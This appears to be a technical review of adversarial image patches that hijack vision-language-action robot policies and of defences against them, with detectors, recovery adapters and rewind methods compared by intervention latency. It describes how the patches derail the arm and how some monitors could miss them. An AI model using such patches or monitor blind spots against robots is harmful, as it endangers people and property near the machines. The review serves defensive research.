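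Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used a fixed manoeuvre in which the arm paused, opened its gripper if it had been closing it, and drew back. Of 66 failed OpenVLA-OFT episodes, 14 contained a moment from which continuing gave a reasonable chance of success, and 33 contained a moment from which the manoeuvre did. But with the manoeuvre, the number of recoverable episodes for a deliberately weakened version of the same model fell from 50 to 43 out of 51. Both groups studied failures without an adversary, and nobody has tried either method on the states that Wu and colleagues saved.

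Some researchers define "recoverable" more broadly. *RoboRecover* (2026) counts a state as recoverable if other policies could still complete the task from it. Many of the states in which OpenVLA-OFT failed might qualify, because the objects are still within reach. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) starts robots in disturbed states and gives them up to 520 steps to finish. This tests whether the policy can recover at all, whereas Wu and colleagues test whether it can recover before a time limit that runs from the start of the episode.

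The saved states would make it easy to apply both standards. Researchers could restore each state in which the robot failed after the patch, double the remaining steps, and run it again. If recovery after five chunks rose from 36% to nearly 90%, the patch would mainly have caused a delay, much of which would not matter for a robot without a strict deadline. If recovery barely rose, the patch would have left the robot in a position the policy never learned to leave. Researchers would also need to run the test on the matched controls to see whether the adversarial excess shrinks along with the failures.

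### A patch that software removes

Wu and colleagues tested only one family of patches, designed to disrupt the model's internal representation at a single moment, not to cause lasting damage. An attack designed to cause lasting damage might leave the robot in worse states after a shorter exposure. Patches that directly target the arm's movement might do more or less lasting harm, depending on whether the positions they produce resemble any in the demonstrations.

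The experiment also took place entirely in simulation, in two LIBERO suites. A simulated arm can press against the table or strike an object without breaking either. On a real robot, the same two seconds could trigger a safety stop or damage something, and extra time would not reverse that.

The patch disappears at a single chunk boundary because software stops adding it to the images. A printed patch leaves a real camera's view gradually as the arm moves, and the robot may query the policy several times while only part of the patch is visible. If the patch left a wrist camera's view because the attack had pulled the arm away, it could return to view as the arm headed back to the task, exposing the robot to the attack again during recovery. This can't happen when software removes the patch for good.

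Covering a physical patch, unlike removing it, still hides part of the scene. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a random patch that stayed in view lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Long by 11 points and did far more harm to the original OpenVLA. A plain cover may be less distracting than random pixels, but the clean images in the experiment are the best case for a defender.

Physical experiments have so far left the patch in place. Ye and colleagues put a printed patch on the wall behind a real robot arm to make the arm pick up a watch instead of a toy bee. The arm picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for a patch they had optimized without accounting for the robot's changing path. The patch stayed at the same spot on the wall, so the trials did not test whether the policy recovers once the patch is gone.

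*Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) tests disruptions that begin between 30% and 70% of the way through a normal run. They include blurred images in simulation and a covered camera on a real robot. The simulated disruptions are ordinary faults rather than attacks, and they last until the episode ends.

By November 2026, no other team seems to have published a replication of Wu and colleagues' result, or a test in which a printed patch leaves a real camera's view and the robot carries on. A real arm can't return to a saved instant, so such a test would have to compare separate trials and would need far more of them to detect the same effect. With 15 trials per condition, even a gap as large as 36% versus 87% recovery would mean about 5 successes against 13.

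## How soon an intervention has to come

Most episodes can still succeed if a defender removes the patch quickly. In Wu and colleagues' removal experiment, the robot finished 71% of LIBERO-Long episodes when the patch disappeared one chunk after onset, but only 36% when it disappeared after five. Unlike the software in that experiment, a real defence has to detect the attack first, and the robot usually keeps moving in the meantime.

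Intervention latency is the time from when an attack begins to affect the robot's actions to when a defence acts. For OpenVLA-OFT, a latency of one chunk is 0.4 seconds and five chunks is 2 seconds. A defence that only cleans the images can act only once per query, so if it misses the patch, its next chance comes 0.4 seconds later.

Wu and colleagues defined onset as the first of two consecutive chunk boundaries at which the patch shifts the action by more than a random patch usually does. A defence that looked for the same sign would act at least one chunk after onset, because it would have to wait for the second boundary to confirm the shift. A defence that recognised the patch itself could act sooner, possibly before any action went wrong.

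### A policy trained on attacked states

The same study tested how well a defence still worked after each of these delays. The researchers trained a recovery adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how OpenVLA-OFT responds to a patched image. To collect training data, they attacked the original policy and saved the states it reached one, two and five chunks after onset. They kept only the states from which the original policy succeeded without the patch and failed with it. This left 151 of 303 states on LIBERO-Long and 198 of 348 on LIBERO-Goal.

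In each of these states, the original policy π₀ chose an action from the clean image. The adapted policy π_θ learned to produce the same action from the patched image by minimizing

‖π_θ(R(s) ⊕ δ) − π₀(R(s))‖₁

The researchers mixed in ordinary demonstrations so that the policy would not forget how to work without a patch.

Like DAgger, this method trains on states the robot reaches, including those that only an attack would produce. But the teacher is the original policy, not an expert, so the adapter can learn to ignore the patch but has no examples of how to escape from a position where the original policy would be stuck even with a clean image.

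In the test, the original policy controlled the robot until one or five chunks after onset, when the adapter took over. The patch stayed in view until the episode ended. The test patches were not used to train the adapter but came from the same family as the training patches. The table shows the share of episodes that succeeded, averaged over three training runs for each trained method.

| Method | Long, 1 chunk late | Long, 5 chunks late | Goal, 1 chunk late | Goal, 5 chunks late |
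|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Training on ordinary image distortions | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning | 48.7% | 21.8% | 85.7% | 45.2% |
| Recovery adapter, states from 1 chunk only | 41.0% | 21.8% | 84.5% | 40.5% |
| Recovery adapter | 47.4% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning did about as well as the recovery adapter, even though it pastes patches onto images from normal demonstrations and so never trains the policy on a state that an attack produced. In this experiment, the delay mattered much more than the choice of method. At any given delay, the three methods that trained on patched images were within 8 percentage points of one another, but waiting four more chunks lowered their scores by 19 to 49 points.

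The samples are small, with 26 episodes on LIBERO-Long and 28 on LIBERO-Goal. The three training runs reuse the same episodes, so they add little information about other situations. For the adapter, the drop is about 7 episodes on LIBERO-Long and about 14 on LIBERO-Goal, so the LIBERO-Goal drop is much harder to attribute to chance.

Wu and colleagues also say that they tested the adapter only on states from which the original policy could recover, which makes the results look better than they would on a random sample of attacked states. It is unclear when the states had to be recoverable. The number of eligible episodes is the same at both delays, 26 out of 30 attempted on LIBERO-Long, yet in the removal experiment barely a third of episodes were still recoverable after five chunks. They may therefore have applied the condition earlier in the episode, and some of the late failures may have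 started from unrecoverable states.

The removal experiment suggests how much of the harm came from the patch still being in view. On LIBERO-Goal after five chunks, the robot recovered in 39.3% of episodes when the patch was removed, and the adapter succeeded in 39.3% with the patch still there. The exact match is a coincidence, since the experiments used different numbers of episodes, but the similar rates suggest that the robot's position was the main obstacle by then. On LIBERO-Long, the adapter did worse than removal at both delays (47% against 71%, and 20.5% against 36%), probably because the patch was still misleading it.

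The adapted policy could also run from the first frame, though Wu and colleagues did not report testing this. Without an attack, it succeeded about as often as the original policy (93.3% for both on LIBERO-Long), although this comparison used only 30 episodes. Running it from the start would avoid latency and the need for a detector, but would probably protect only against patches similar to those in its training. Latency is a bigger problem for defences meant to handle unfamiliar attacks, because they first have to detect that something is wrong.

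### Checking the camera against the joints

A patch can change how the model interprets an image of the arm, but it can't change the readings from the sensors in the arm's joints. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, used this to detect attacks. From the joint readings, the arm's known shape and the camera's position, their method computes where the gripper should appear in the image. It then finds the parts of the image that the model represents as looking like the robot. The score is

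D = √(Σ_k p_k · r_k²)

where p_k is the share of the robot-like signal in image region k, and r_k is the distance from that region to the nearest one that the gripper really occupies. If all of the signal is on the gripper, D is zero. If 4% of it moves to a patch ten regions away, D is 2.

When the disagreement D exceeds a threshold, the method masks the regions that contribute most to it, one at a time, until D falls below the threshold or the method reaches a fixed limit. The model chooses its action only after this check, so a patch that the method catches and fully masks at the first query never moves the robot.

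The researchers ran 100 episodes in each of four LIBERO suites. These are average success rates, calculated from their results for each suite:

| Model | Condition | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | No attack | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA | The type of patch that Wu and colleagues used | 0.3% | 62.0% |
| OpenVLA | Patch that hides the real robot from the model | 2.0% | 62.3% |
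| OpenVLA | A second robot arm in the image | 4.0% | 60.3% |
| π0 | No attack | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| π0 | The type of patch that Wu and colleagues used | 81.5% | 92.3% |
| π0 | Patch that hides the real robot from the model | 21.3% | 89.3% |
| π0 | A second robot arm in the image | 45.3% | 83.0% |

The team tested five other patches, four on OpenVLA only and one on both models, and got similar results with the defence on. On a real arm, OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a patch alone, and 16 of 20 with the patch and the defence.

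Wang and colleagues did not measure a detection delay, but they did measure how often the check flags individual frames. With OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long, it flagged 91.8% of attacked frames and 2.3% of clean ones. If misses were independent, the check would miss two attacked frames in a row less than 1% of the time. Real misses probably cluster, but the patch was in view from the beginning and the defence usually had a chance to act before the robot had moved far. The high success rates are therefore consistent with the results of Wu and colleagues, because they show that cleaning can work when it starts early, but not that it can help a robot recover after an attack has already moved it off course.

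The paper also does not report how long the check takes to run. To locate a patch, the check processes 16 noisy copies of the image and reruns the vision part of the model after masking each region. It is unclear whether all this fits into 0.4 seconds. The method also depends on the patch distorting the model's perception of the robot, so a patch that disguised the mug without changing how the model perceives the gripper could escape detection for the whole episode.

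### How long a decision takes

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how long its defence takes. The defence looks for image regions that attract more of the model's attention than the arm's position explains. It tries several ways of covering or repairing each region, and keeps the edit that best reduces attention to that region while leaving the model confident about its next action. The full search runs every 20 control steps, and the robot reuses the chosen edit in between.

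OpenVLA succeeded in 68.8% of episodes without a patch. Under a patch designed to maximize the action error, it succeeded in none of 240 episodes without a defence, in 52.9% with RECLAIM, and in 40.8% with PAD, an older cleaning method that uses a separate model to outline the patch. The table compares the time these methods take with the time available.

| | Time | Control steps at 20 a second |
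|---|---|---|
| One action chunk | 0.40 s | 8 |
| Longest latency tested with the recovery adapter | 2.00 s | 40 |
| OpenVLA without a defence, per action | 0.27 s | 5 |
| RECLAIM, average per action | 0.55 s | 11 |
| PAD, average per action | 2.42 s | 48 |
| RECLAIM, full search | 5.85 s | 117 |

A full search takes almost three times as long as the exposure that left Wu and colleagues' robot unable to finish most episodes. Even OpenVLA alone is too slow to produce 20 actions a second on Zhu and colleagues' hardware. These delays do no harm in simulation, because the simulator can pause until the next action is ready.

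A real robot can wait too, if its surroundings allow it. An arm that stands still during the search takes no wrong actions, and a mug on a table will be in the same place six seconds later. The harm to the state depends on how many wrong actions the robot carries out before the defence takes effect, so a slow check that blocks the next action can be better than a quick one that runs while the arm moves. But stopping does not help if the robot is handling objects on a moving conveyor belt, and stopping for six seconds for every second of movement would make most tasks impractical.

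The schedule also adds a delay. If a patch comes into view just after a full search, the next search starts up to 19 steps (0.95 seconds) later. Searching at every step would avoid this delay, but success fell to 4.2% when Zhu and colleagues tried it. They attribute the drop to the loss of continuity between one edit and the next.

### Waiting for evidence

Many other monitors look for signs that the robot is failing, whatever the reason. Their computing time is often negligible, but a failure can take a while to show. In *Progress Probes P^2*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that estimates from a model's internal activity how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind a typical successful run. Reading the estimate takes about 0.03 milliseconds.

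Suppose a successful run normally takes 400 steps and the alarm goes off when the robot is 10% of the task behind schedule. If an attack stops all progress, the robot falls behind by 0.25% of the task at each step, so the alarm goes off after 40 steps, or two seconds. This is the same as the longer delay in the adapter experiment.

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared five monitors on episodes that failed without an attack. On average, the alarms came 53% to 75% of the way through the episode. At a 5% false-alarm rate, no monitor caught more than 11% of the failures in the first quarter of the episode. Measuring detection latency would also require knowing when each failure began, because some may have begun late.

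In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) provided that information by going through episodes frame by frame and marking when the robot first clearly left the task. On LIBERO-Long, their detector's average alarm at its most accurate setting came before the average marked moment. Because this compares two averages, very early alarms in some episodes could hide late ones in others. A person also marks a failure when it becomes visible, and the action deviation that Wu and colleagues use to mark onset may come well before that. The detector was also much better at telling failing moments from normal ones for π0 than for OpenVLA, the model whose successor Wu and colleagues attacked.

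Longer chunks make any such delay worse. A robot that executes 50 actions per query at 20 actions a second goes 2.5 seconds without a new decision, longer than the whole exposure in the removal experiment. *VLA-Corrector* predicts how each action should change the camera view and compares the prediction with what the camera records. After several mismatches in a row, it discards the rest of the chunk and queries the policy again. In the RoboTwin simulator, this raised π0.5's success rate from 65.4% to 73.1%, while shortening the executed part of each chunk to 30 actions, with about the same amount of computation, raised it to 69.4%. That test covered ordinary errors, not attacks. If an attack makes the arm carry out a wrong movement exactly as commanded, the view could change as predicted and the monitor might not react.

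### Cleaning the image or moving the robot

Even a method that cleans the camera images perfectly leaves the robot where the attack has put it, perhaps with its gripper closed in mid-air. Returning the robot to an earlier position undoes at least that part of the damage. But if the adversarial patch is still in view, it can mislead the policy again.

Rewind-IL, the system that Zheng and colleagues built around the TIDE monitor, returns the robot to a checkpoint when TIDE raises an alarm. Before deployment, a vision-language model watches videos of the demonstrations and marks safe intermediate moments as checkpoints, such as just after a successful grasp. The system stores the policy's internal representation of each checkpoint and, during the task, tracks which one the robot has most recently passed. After an alarm, the system moves the arm straight back to the joint position it had at that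 checkpoint, discards the planned actions and starts again from there.

Tests on a real two-armed robot covered six tasks, with 20 trials per task in each condition. When no one interfered, the system raised average success from 66.7% to 80.0%. In a harder test, a person nudged objects or reopened drawers until the robot visibly failed at part of the task. Success was then 18.3% without the system and 76.7% with it.

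Where the arm rewound to mattered most. When it rewound only until the alarm stopped, instead of all the way to a checkpoint, success under interference was 20.8%, barely better than doing nothing. Zheng and colleagues explain that the arm stopped on the path that had led to the failure. When they kept the checkpoints but used a different detector, success was 67.5%.

Rewind-IL describes the interference in its tests as adversarial, but nobody altered the camera images, so its recovery is untested against the attacks discussed here. Its alarm and its checkpoint matching may both fail under a patch. The alarm, TIDE, never went off against the persistent patch in Jiang's experiment, because the patch shifted successive plans together. The system recognises checkpoints through the policy's own image encoder, which Wu and colleagues' patch disrupts, so it might send the arm to the wrong checkpoint.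 A check against the joint readings could raise the alarm and mask the patch before the system compares checkpoints.

*Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) takes a related approach for policies that predict future images. The policy predicts a set of milestones before the task begins, and after a deviation the method steers the robot toward one of them. A patch already in view at the start could corrupt the milestones too.

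Landeg and Tambe's method, which retraces the arm's recent path, needs no stored checkpoints. It records the arm's actual movements rather than the ones the policy commanded, because an object may have blocked the arm. It also replays the gripper commands in reverse, so the gripper reopens if the arm goes back past the point where the gripper closed. This could undo the early closing that Tae and Lee saw under their patch, as long as the robot had not moved anything in the meantime.

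A false alarm does more harm when the defence responds by rewinding the robot than when it cleans the image, and this affects how soon the defence can reasonably act. A 520-step episode with eight actions per query has 65 queries. With a false-alarm rate of 2.3% per check, as in the joint comparison on LIBERO-Long, about 78% of clean episodes would contain at least one false alarm if the checks were independent. Masking a few image regions for one query in response hardly matters, and OpenVLA's clean success rate on that suite was 55% with the defence and 53% without it. Backing up the arm at every false alarm would waste many steps and might make the robot drop things.

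An intervention helps only if it rescues more episodes than it spoils. Landeg and Tambe write this condition as cF > bS, where F and S are the shares of episodes that would fail and succeed without intervention, c is the fraction of failures rescued, and b is the fraction of successes spoiled. In the LIBERO-Object suite, π0.5 succeeded 124 times for every failure, so spoiling 1% of its successes would outweigh rescuing every failure. Landeg and Tambe's controller therefore rewinds only when the predicted chance of failure exceeds a threshold, set between 90% and 99% depending on the model. A threshold this high probably delays some alarms.

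Retracing also doubles the time lost to the delay. If a defence acts k chunks after onset, the robot has already taken 8k steps along the wrong path and needs another 8k to go back at the same speed. It returns to where it was at onset after 16 steps if the delay is one chunk, and after 80 steps, or four seconds, if the delay is five. Landeg and Tambe doubled the usual step limits in their tests because rewinding uses up steps. Under the standard 520-step limit on LIBERO-Long, an attack with the median onset at step 58 and a five-chunk delay would leave the robot 382 steps to finish the task, instead of the 462 it had at onset.
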